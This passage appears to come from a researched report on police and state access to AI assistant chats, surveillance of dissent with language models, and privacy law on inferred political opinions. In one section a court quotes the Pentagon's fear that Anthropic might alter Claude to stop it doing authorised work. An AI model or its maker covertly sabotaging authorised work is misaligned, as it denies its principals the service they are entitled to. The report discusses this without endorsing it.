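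If a court decided that way, an agency could try to obtain chats with a subpoena, and the only obstacles would be the Constitution and the company's own policy. Even where the Act applies, it doesn't require courts to exclude evidence that police obtained by violating it, and it doesn't keep chats secret once they are in a court file. The lawyer Lee (2026) reports in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that OpenAI cited the Act when it asked an American judge to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed in the families' lawsuits, and that the judge refused.

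Perkins Coie's panelists warned that users who connect an AI assistant to outside plug-ins may have a weaker legal claim to privacy, because more companies can see the data. A demand for such an assistant's data can also reveal more, since the assistant may be able to read workplace messages, browsing history and screenshots as well as email, according to Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*.

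### The 2025 warrant

In September 2025, federal investigators obtained the first known warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. They were looking for the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material and knew only an online username.

An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, a federal police agency, had been chatting with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and pasted in some of the exchanges. In one, the administrator asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. Another produced verses in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A.", according to heise online's *Precedent*, and neither exchange was related to the crime.

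The warrant described the unknown user by these prompts, ChatGPT's replies and an approximate date, April 18, 2025. It required OpenAI to provide the user's name, account credentials, session histories, internet addresses and other identifying information for that month. According to press reports, it also covered payment data and the user's other conversations. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

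Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that investigators identified the suspect from details he had shared with the agent, so OpenAI's data may not have led to the identification. Abdalla, however, writes that the request helped, and some headlines credited the ChatGPT data with identifying him.

Pfefferkorn is wary of such warrants but thinks this one was properly drawn. The agent already had strong evidence against one person and lacked only a name. Many people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but hardly anyone else would have received the same long replies, so the risk of naming an innocent user was very small.

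### When the prompt is about a protest

A reverse prompt request, which asks a company to identify whoever typed a given prompt, is much more dangerous when the prompt is common. Suppose somebody smashes a bank's windows during the illustrator's march, and the police ask OpenAI for everyone who asked about the march in the week before. If 300 people had asked and two of them broke the windows, the police would also get the names of 298 people who had not, including the illustrator, a journalist, and a shopkeeper who wanted to know when to close.

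The police would also have a list of 300 people interested in a particular protest, without needing a model to infer anyone's politics. If they also obtained the chat histories, as they reportedly did with the 2025 warrant, they could use a model to guess at those people's other political views.

OpenAI's rules would give it grounds to refuse a request for every account that typed a given prompt, because a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". But Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find the one account that typed a prompt, it can presumably list all the accounts that typed it. She has asked whether the company would fight a warrant for the users who typed prompts about protesting. Under a gag order, those users would not know about the warrant, so only OpenAI could challenge it.

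The law on such requests is unsettled. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that geofence warrants are "general warrants", the open-ended warrants that the Fourth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Chatrie* and sent it back to a lower court. State courts disagree about warrants to identify everyone who searched Google for a given term. Colorado's supreme court found a right to privacy in search history under the state constitution, but Pennsylvania's found none, according to NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from an association of defence lawyers. The Colorado judges also held that such a warrant needs special care because searching is a form of expression. That argument is stronger for prompts, because people often explain in them why they want to know something.

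The Colorado case also best illustrates the investigators' side. After an arson attack killed five people in a Denver house, the police found their suspects by asking Google who had searched for the address. Few people have an innocent reason to search for a particular private house. Without such requests the police may have no lead, as in *Chatrie*, and every request still needs a judge's approval. Chats are also useful against known suspects, and American investigators have sought or used them in cases of arson, fraud, child exploitation and vandalism.

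Civil-liberties groups mostly accept targeted warrants. They object to searching everyone's records to find a suspect, and to how quickly police come to depend on such searches. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it ended these searches of its Location History data by moving the records onto users' devices. The EFF also fears that people will stop asking chatbots about subjects such as how to stay safe at a protest. It wants companies to promise to fight bulk demands in court, warn users in advance and regularly publish the number of demands.

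A rule based on how many innocent people would ask the same question could satisfy much of both cases. It would allow the Sherlock Holmes request and forbid the one about the march, even if the broken windows were a serious crime.

Police may not need a reverse prompt request if the political text is already public. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics*, a lawyer describes a government subpoena seeking the identity of a client who had criticised the immigration agency ICE. Some of the posts were just an expletive followed by the agency's name. The lawyer suspects the government was reacting to a post that seemed to refer to where an ICE officer had lived. In *US demands Reddit unmask ICE critic, summons firm to grand jury*, the government first used an agency summons and, after the user challenged it in court, a grand jury subpoena. If someone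 anonymously posted a link to a political conversation with ChatGPT, a subpoena for account details could be enough to identify them.

### Are chats privileged?

American law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. It also protects "work product", the material that a lawyer or client prepares for a lawsuit. In 2026, courts began to rule on whether either protection covers conversations with a chatbot, and their rulings have conflicted.

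In February, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against Bradley Heppner, the defendant in the New York fraud case. FBI agents had searched his home and seized 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude about his defence (Jones Day, 2026). Heppner argued that he had written them to get legal advice and had later given them to his lawyers. Morrison Foerster's *Privilege in the Age of AI* lists the facts that counted against him: Claude's terms gave him no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, no lawyer had told him to use it, and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' thinking.

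Richard Kim, a former chief executive accused of defrauding investors, tried to stop the government from obtaining any of his ChatGPT records. According to the court reporter Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI to wait while she considered his motion. She then refused to block the warrant, but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later.

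Users have had more success protecting their chat records in private disputes. New York state judge Rhonda Fischer blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because she considered them protected legal research, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). A Texas court also treated a person's consultation of ChatGPT in a commercial dispute as privileged, according to גיל's article *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (2026) in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*.

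These rulings would help the illustrator only if she were preparing for a legal case, because no American privilege covers a conversation just for being about politics. *Heppner* could still affect political chats, because prosecutors may argue that if a company's terms mean a chat is not confidential, the user has no Fourth Amendment privacy in it either. Rakoff did not decide that question, and he ruled four months before *Chatrie*.

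### Europe and Britain

The rules that protect chat records depend partly on where the user lives. OpenAI serves people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge before that company will disclose any user data, except in an emergency. On paper, this protects a European user's name and payment details better than an American's, which can be obtained with a subpoena.

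Police elsewhere in Europe normally have to go through the Irish authorities, although OpenAI may answer a foreign order directly if that is consistent with Irish and EU law and with human rights norms. The EU's e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from August 2026, is meant to speed this up. It lets a court in one member state order a company in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must be involved in orders for the content of communications, and the suspected crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation covers communication services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, so European courts may face an argument like the American one about whether a chatbot qualifies.

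Under an agreement with the United States that took effect in 2022, British authorities can send orders for data directly to American providers, without review by an American judge. The orders must concern serious crime, defined as crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and may not target people in the United States. American law also bars foreign governments from using such orders to infringe freedom of speech.

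That condition could matter for protesters, because planning a road blockade with an assistant's help could count as serious crime in Britain. The offence of intentionally causing a public nuisance carries up to ten years in prison there, and courts have jailed climate activists for it. If the illustrator lived in London and her march was meant to block a bridge, British police might be able to request her chats from the company in California. The company could object that the order infringed her freedom of speech, but only if it noticed that the order concerned a protest.

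## How states use AI to look for dissent

A government looking for dissent searches what many people have written to find out who opposes it, whereas police who send an AI company a warrant are usually investigating a particular crime. The government could search social media posts and intercepted messages, as governments did before language models existed, or people's chats with AI assistants.

Nearly all the public evidence concerns social media. There is no public case of a government mining assistant chats for political dissent at scale. Such cases could exist without being known, since security services rarely reveal their methods and companies report national-security demands only in wide ranges. But governments would likely start with social media anyway, because their opponents often post in public to persuade others, and anyone can collect those posts without an AI company's help.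 Most assistant chats, by contrast, are requests for information or practical help.

### What language models change

A keyword filter costs little to run, but it finds only the words on its list. Zu's word list missed more than half of the political chats, although those users weren't trying to hide anything. Critics in a censored country often avoid the listed words on purpose.

Human readers understand irony and slang, but they are slow. If an agency wanted to check 10 million posts a day at ten seconds each, it would need about 27,800 hours of reading, or nearly 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts. A language model would need to process 3 billion tokens to read the same posts, assuming 300 tokens for each post and its instructions. At ten cents per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model, that would cost $300 a day.

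A state agency can describe what it is looking for in ordinary language instead of guessing every phrase a critic might use, and one AI model can apply that description in many languages. The model can then collect everything one person has posted and write a profile, for a small fraction of what human labellers cost.

AI saves an agency less once the agency acts on the results. When the posts it is looking for are rare, most of the model's flags will be false positives, so the agency must either have people check them or accept punishing the wrong people.

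### China's rules for chatbot companies

Chinese law gives the state a way to learn what some people say to AI assistants. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or endangers national security. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service must act against the user, for example by restricting the account. It must also keep the records and report the matter to the authorities.

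China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover software that generates text as well as faked images and voices. Providers must verify users' real identities and check both what users type and what the system produces, by software or by hand. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run online services to keep network logs for at least six months and to give the police and state security agencies technical help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation to support intelligence work.

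These duties can cover political speech because inciting subversion of state power is a crime in China. If the Chicago illustrator lived in Shanghai and asked a Chinese assistant to draft a leaflet against the Communist Party, the company would have to block the text and might have to report her. The company would already know her real identity, so the police would not need a reverse prompt request to find her.

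The Interim Measures also require providers to protect what users type and not to collect unnecessary personal information. These rules limit what companies may do with chats but do little to stop the security agencies from demanding them.

The text of these laws is public, but outsiders can't see how the authorities apply them to chats. Chinese providers publish nothing comparable to OpenAI's counts of government requests, so it is unclear whether they report many political users, a few or none. Filtering may also leave them less to report, because an assistant that refuses to discuss a banned subject shortens the conversation, and users who meet a few refusals will probably stop raising the subject.

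### The monitoring tools OpenAI found

The most detailed public descriptions of Chinese tools for finding critics come from OpenAI, which banned the people who were using ChatGPT to work on the tools. The text-searching tools it describes were for social media, and it does not describe any tool for searching conversations with AI assistants.

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a product called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the product collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching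 protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

OpenAI could not verify any of these claims, and people selling a surveillance product have a reason to exaggerate. One account asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code, which is stronger evidence that somebody was building it. The code mostly named Llama 3.1 8B as the model for the analysis. That small model did poorly at guessing people's political parties in Lee and colleagues' tests, but the Qianyue tool had a much easier task, because it only had to recognise open statements, such as calls to join a demonstration.

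In October 2025 OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described two more proposals. One user wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs travelled. That comparison might not need a language model. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either system.

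Other users tried to investigate particular critics. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not contain the answers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the best-corroborated case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing dissidents. They also mentioned Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own machines.

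OpenAI's investigators looked for traces of these activities online and found several. One status report claimed that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian. In 2023, Voice of America's Chinese service reported a rumour that he had died, and that August an X account calling itself his funeral committee posted an obituary. Another status report described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had already linked a site with the same unusual Chinese title to a known influence operation.

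This is good evidence that the campaign exists, but most of it concerns the harassment of people the operators had already identified, so it provides little evidence of how well AI finds unknown critics. The size of the staff also suggests that people are still needed to act on the results of cheap text analysis.

OpenAI is the only source for most of these details, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. In its October account, it contrasts the "democratic AI" it wants to build with China's. But OpenAI also published findings that weaken its case. In October it found no sign that Chinese agencies had adopted ChatGPT as institutions, and the posts it traced from a campaign against Japan's prime minister had attracted almost no attention.

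A ban probably does little to hinder such operators. They lost a good tool for editing and programming, but their own tools appear to have run on Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone can download and no company can switch off.

OpenAI learned about all this from the operators' chats. The operators had made it easy by pasting in their own sales pitches, code and status reports. The bans are therefore a documented case of a company working out people's political activities from their conversations with an assistant, although the people it caught seem to have been working for a state.

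### American screening of visa holders

In the United States, the documented searches for political views have been of foreigners' social media posts. In 2025, after campus protests over the war in Gaza, the Trump administration began arresting foreign students and academics and trying to deport them. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued that March. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025), they alleged that a programme called "Catch and Revoke" used AI to flag posts critical of Israel, and that the people it flagged faced arrest, loss of their visas and deportation.

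Government witnesses denied at the July 2025 trial that any such policy existed, according to GBH's *Judge finds Trump administration unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over Gaza war protests* (2025). Judge William Young ruled against the government that September. On January 22, 2026, he declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the plaintiffs. He also ordered a remedy to let members of the two associations quickly challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court put that part on hold. The appeal was still active in August 2026, according to the ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio*.

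It is less clear how much of the searching AI did. According to Duke Law, the plaintiffs' own post-trial brief described a Homeland Security "tiger team" that reviewed thousands of social media posts, which sounds like staff reading them. The ruling was about why the government targeted these people, and targeting them for that reason would be unlawful whether software or an analyst had found their posts.

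Three labour unions make the claim about AI more directly in another lawsuit. Their complaint of May 2026, published by EFF (2026), alleges that the government uses automated tools and AI to monitor the online speech of foreigners living lawfully in the country, especially those at universities, for views it dislikes. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the unions also object that people renewing visas had to make their social media profiles public. A complaint gives only one side's account, so the unions' description of the AI system is weaker evidence than Young's findings after a trial.

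The government has had more success defending its checks on people applying to enter the country. Inside Higher Ed reports that a judge threw out a challenge to a rule that made student visa applicants unlock their social media accounts so officials could look for "any indications of hostility" toward the United States. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute reports in *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) that another court temporarily blocked a policy of denying or revoking the visas of foreign researchers and fact-checkers because of their work in July 2026.

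All these disputes involve public speech or published work, and people whose right to stay in the country the government can withdraw. Chats could still become part of such a dispute by accident, for example if a student posts a link to a ChatGPT conversation about Gaza.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fell out over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was about using the model to analyse data the military had obtained elsewhere, not about access to ordinary users' chats.

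The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivering it. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

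The Pentagon and Anthropic both said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for it and called it illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On that view, a contract limited to lawful uses already rules out such surveillance, and a separate ban only gives a supplier a veto over military decisions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking such a veto.

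Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The strongest support for his argument is the data broker loophole, government agencies' claim that they may buy personal data without a warrant. When a few analysts had to read such data, most people in it were protected because there was too much to read. A language model could turn the same records into a political profile of every person, and each step might be lawful. In a joint brief, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two civil-liberties groups, also warned an appeals court about applying AI to the large amounts of data that the Pentagon and other agencies collect (ACLU and CDT 2026).

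On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors not to do business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In October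 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, suggests that the court will probably agree, based on its record.

Neither court had to decide how far the government may use AI to monitor Americans. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomes the California ruling but objects that people's privacy still depends on what a few companies are willing to refuse, because Congress has not passed a law on such monitoring.

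#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government cut off Anthropic. The original contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI added stricter wording, published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The new wording bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including tracking them through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

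The clause on bought data addresses Anthropic's main worry better than a general reference to the law would. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow an analyst to collect information about Americans while investigating someone else. American surveillance law generally counts citizens and permanent residents as U.S. persons, but not people on student or work visas. The contract also binds only the Pentagon, while the State Department and Homeland Security screen visa holders. It would therefore give a foreign student in Boston little protection.

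OpenAI argues that its ban is easier to enforce than Anthropic's was, because the model runs only on cloud servers where OpenAI can operate its own classifiers, and its staff with security clearances stay involved. This is an advantage over a contract whose author can't see how the customer uses the model. But it requires someone to monitor the prompts of the people doing the surveillance, and a classifier may not be able to tell whether the person in a file is American. The Intercept (2026) was unconvinced, and wrote that the company's confused messaging raised further questions about how far it would go to please the government.

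### Do people hold back?

People may censor themselves if they think someone is reading. *Self-Censorship Under Law*, a 2022 study of Hong Kong's national security law, defines self-censorship as withholding or falsifying what one would say for fear of repercussions. Self-censorship therefore leaves fewer clues to a person's opinions in a chat log, or misleading ones.

The studies of AI assistants are small and do not measure political self-censorship. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants tried a chatbot with a panel that helped them notice private details in their messages. Seven said it had made them more cautious. One said they now thought before sending a prompt, and removed or faked private details where possible. These interview statements do not show how much people's later messages changed.

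*User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (2024) found similar unease without any privacy tool. When one participant asked the chatbot BlenderBot for help getting a raise, it asked for his email address and password, and he worried that it might contact his boss. The study concludes that people who feel watched may hold back, but it did not measure how much they withheld.

The measured evidence comes from social media. *Self-Censorship Under Law* cites earlier research on Turkey, where the government arrested thousands of people after the attempted coup of 2016. Turkish users deleted far more of their old tweets and posted significantly fewer on certain sensitive subjects. It is hard to tell how much of this came from fear of being watched and how much from fear of prison, though the two are linked for a critic of the government. The study also notes that very little large-scale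 research has measured such changes.

Users of Chinese social media said in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) that they censored themselves to avoid having their posts deleted, losing their accounts or being summoned by the police. Those who felt a stronger need to censor themselves said it did more to reduce their wish to speak. They also tended to support censorship more, perhaps because they dealt with it by changing their own behaviour instead of questioning the system. The study asked people about their attitudes, so it can't show whether the need to self-censor or the support for censorship came first.

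The ACLU of Maine, which is campaigning against the policy, says foreign students and academics in the United States have pulled out of conferences and stayed home from protests since the arrests began. Its account fits Young's finding that officials intended to discourage protected speech.

These results may not carry over to assistants. A tweet is visible to strangers, employers and the police, while a chat feels private, so people may hold back less in a chat even if the company keeps a copy. In Zu's data, users in authoritarian countries do not seem to avoid politics, but they lean more toward asking for information, as one would expect if they want to learn about politics without giving their own opinions.

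## What data-protection law says about inferred political opinions

Under European Union law, a company that infers a user's politics from chats about other things needs the same strict justification as one that records an opinion the user stated. American privacy law mostly gives no special protection to inferred or stated political opinions, except in records that federal agencies keep.

### What counts as "revealing" an opinion

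The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground to use such information, and its own "legitimate interest" can be enough. Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data, which includes personal data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. Those that matter most for chats cover data used with the person's explicit consent and data the person has "manifestly made public".

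A user who writes "I vote Green" has plainly revealed a political opinion. In 2022 the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled on a case in which the sensitive information had to be inferred. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A declaration could include a partner's name, from which a reader might deduce the declarant's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing the name fell under Article 9, because data can reveal something through "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing".

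The Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions, but the answer (in case C-184/20) mentions only sexual orientation. A 2023 ruling on Meta, in case C-252/21, covers political opinions too. Meta was collecting data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and linking it to their accounts. According to the text in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), this falls under Article 9 whenever it allows information in any of the protected categories to be revealed. Lewis Silkin's *The end of consent-less tracking by online platforms in the EU*, a law firm's summary, lists political party websites among the examples.

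In the full judgment, *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn it. The prohibition therefore covers wrong guesses about someone's party. The court also held that visiting a website does not make the visit "manifestly public", and that clicking a "Like" button makes the click public only if the user has knowingly chosen to show it to an unlimited number of people. A private chat with an assistant is even less public, though a user who posts a share link may have published that conversation.

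Critics object that the rule has no clear limit. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) says the court gave little guidance on when merely visiting a site reveals sensitive information. The legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, in Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025), finds the word "reveal" hard to apply because AI needs only a few data points to attribute a sensitive trait to someone. Taken literally, the rule could make every long chat history special category data, and a company would need explicit consent even to store chats about recipes. The rule is much easier to apply to a company that infers someone's political opinions and keeps the result.

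### The Austrian Post case

The closest precedent for inferring political opinions is the case of Austrian Post, which estimated which parties people were likely to favour, without asking them, and sold addresses for political mailings. According to *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), a commentary by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, the company used location data and other information, and eventually received a penalty of €16 million.

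One man who learned that the company had linked him with a party he disliked sued for €1,000, although it had not shared the label with anyone. In 2023 the EU court held that a person must show actual damage from a GDPR breach to receive compensation, but that the damage can be emotional and need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. For most people the sum at stake would be too small to justify a lawsuit, so enforcement depends largely on regulators.

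### The attempt to exclude inferences

A European Commission draft leaked in November 2025 would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a trait about a specific person. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that Article 9 would still have protected a statement such as "I support the EPP" (a European party), but not an opinion inferred from browsing history.

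According to the draft, inferred data usually pose no significant risk, especially when nobody can be certain that they are true of a particular person, and the GDPR's general rules are enough. Companies find it hard to separate sensitive data from the rest. But noyb points out that people who keep a trait to themselves are often those who most need protection, and the draft would have protected only those who had announced it. This objection is especially strong for dissent. Uncertain inferences still carry risk, because an official who acts on a wrong guess harms someone who never held the opinion.

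The European Commission dropped the change to the scope of sensitive data before publishing its proposal, known as the Digital Omnibus, according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

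The proposal still contains an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI systems. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, it would apply only where a company does not aim to process such data but some remains anyway. An AI company could rely on the exception for political remarks scattered through training data, but not for deliberately sorting users by party.

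The EU member states agreed on a negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and allows the use of sensitive data for AI training with safeguards, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. It would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right for people to object. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate the final text. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to noyb's *Ranking*, so the rules could still change, but for now inferred political opinions remain under Article 9.

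### Political advertising and the AI Act

EU Regulation 2024/900 adds rules for online political advertising, most of which have applied since October 2025. An advertiser may use personal data to target a political advert only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even then, the advertiser may not profile people using special category data. A party therefore can't target users an AI company has labelled as the party's likely supporters, even if those users agreed. Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than apply the rules.

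A campaign might try to avoid the ban by targeting a nonpolitical interest that correlates with party support, such as hunting, so that no political label exists. If the campaign chose the interest because it indicates people's politics, the Meta ruling suggests that Article 9 still applies, but a regulator would have to show that the interest and people's politics were linked.

The EU's AI Act also bans companies from using systems that sort individuals by their political opinions, but only when the systems infer those opinions from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour such as the face or voice. The ban would cover software that guessed a user's politics from the sound of their voice in a spoken chat, but not a model that read the transcript.

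The Act also bans AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. For example, a police force could not lawfully use AI to predict who will riot from people's general chat histories, but it could use AI to analyse the chats of someone it already had evidence against.

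The GDPR does not cover police investigations or national security. A separate EU directive lets police use data revealing political opinions only where strictly necessary, and intelligence agencies mostly answer to national law. Article 9 of the GDPR therefore offers little protection against the authorities most interested in dissent.

### The US Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep a record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment", which protects speech, belief, assembly and petition. An agency may keep such a record if a statute or the person it describes authorises it, or if it is relevant to authorised law enforcement. The Act also limits collecting such records, so an agency can't avoid the restriction by buying them.

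The law enforcement exception is wide, and courts disagree about how long it lasts. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the FBI could keep records that were relevant when it collected them. In 2019 a federal appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete a memo about the editor of the website Antiwar.com, because the bureau could not show that keeping it served any current investigation. Under the Washington court's reading, the FBI could keep a file about someone's protest for decades after the inquiry that produced it ended.

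The US Privacy Act does not distinguish between stated and inferred opinions. A note that someone "probably opposes the president" seems to describe a belief, but the government could argue that a guess based on conversations about recipes does not describe anything the person has said or done. The Act covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it would not help the foreign students and academics whose posts officials have searched.

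### American state laws

About 20 American states have general privacy laws with stricter rules for sensitive data. These laws usually treat religion, health and sexual orientation as sensitive, but not political opinions. California's sensitive category includes philosophical beliefs and trade union membership but not party affiliation. Colorado's rules expressly cover sensitive inferences, so a company there needs consent to infer someone's religion but not how they vote.

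This may be partly because party affiliation is often already on record. About 30 states register voters by party, and campaigns routinely use the lists. Illinois doesn't register voters by party, but its voter records show which party's primary a person voted in. A campaign could learn the Chicago illustrator's party more easily from those records than from her chats, but the records would not show what she thinks about a particular war or whether she plans to march.

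California treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's attitudes or preferences. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers who ask for their data are entitled to see the inferences a business has drawn about them. Having those inferences deleted is harder, because the right to deletion covers data collected from the consumer, and a business can argue that it produced the inferences itself.

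States have also begun to regulate chatbots directly. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots bars companies, with some exceptions, from selling or sharing what users type and from using it to choose adverts. The law would protect a political remark made to a mental health chatbot but not one made to a general assistant.

### A label built from recipes and homework

A company that runs an assistant might label a user "likely opposition voter" because of the recipes she asks for and the homework questions typed on her account. The table compares this guess with a statement from the user herself that she is likely to vote for the opposition.

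| Law | User writes "I vote for the opposition" | Company guesses it from recipes and homework |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Prohibited without explicit consent or another exception | The same, even if the guess is wrong |
| EU political advertising rules | No profiling for political adverts | The same |
| AI Act's biometric ban | Doesn't apply to text | Doesn't apply to text |
| US Privacy Act | Federal agencies may not record it, with exceptions | Probably the same |
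| California's privacy law | Personal but not sensitive | Personal but not sensitive; user can ask to see it |

In the EU, the label is itself data about a political opinion, so the company could not defend itself by arguing that recipes are harmless. Explicit consent has to cover this specific use, so a general agreement to "personalisation" would not be enough. The homework may well come from the user's child, so the label could be based partly on someone else's messages. The Meta ruling applies even when the revealed information is about someone other than the account holder.

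The company could try storing only a code, such as "group 14", and sending that group different material. noyb notes that advertising systems often work this way, by correlation, without any list of people and their traits. If group 14 consisted mostly of opposition supporters, the code would probably still fall under Article 9, but the user would be unlikely to discover what it meant.

She could ask for a copy of her data, which should include the label, and demand that the company delete the label. Correcting it would be awkward, because she would have to tell the company how she really votes. In an American state with no privacy law, she would have no general right even to see the label. Her best hope would be that the company had broken its own privacy promises, which the FTC can treat as deception.

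### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and technology at Oxford, argued in 2019 that European law protected the data people hand over far better than the conclusions companies draw from them. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" covering inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, that are hard to verify, and that are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

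The company that labeled a user's politics from chats about recipes and homework would struggle to justify the label. Few people would accept such chats as a fair basis for judging someone's politics, and Llama could only weakly predict how Indians had voted even from their full chat histories. The proposal would also put the burden of proof on the company, which knows how it made the guess.

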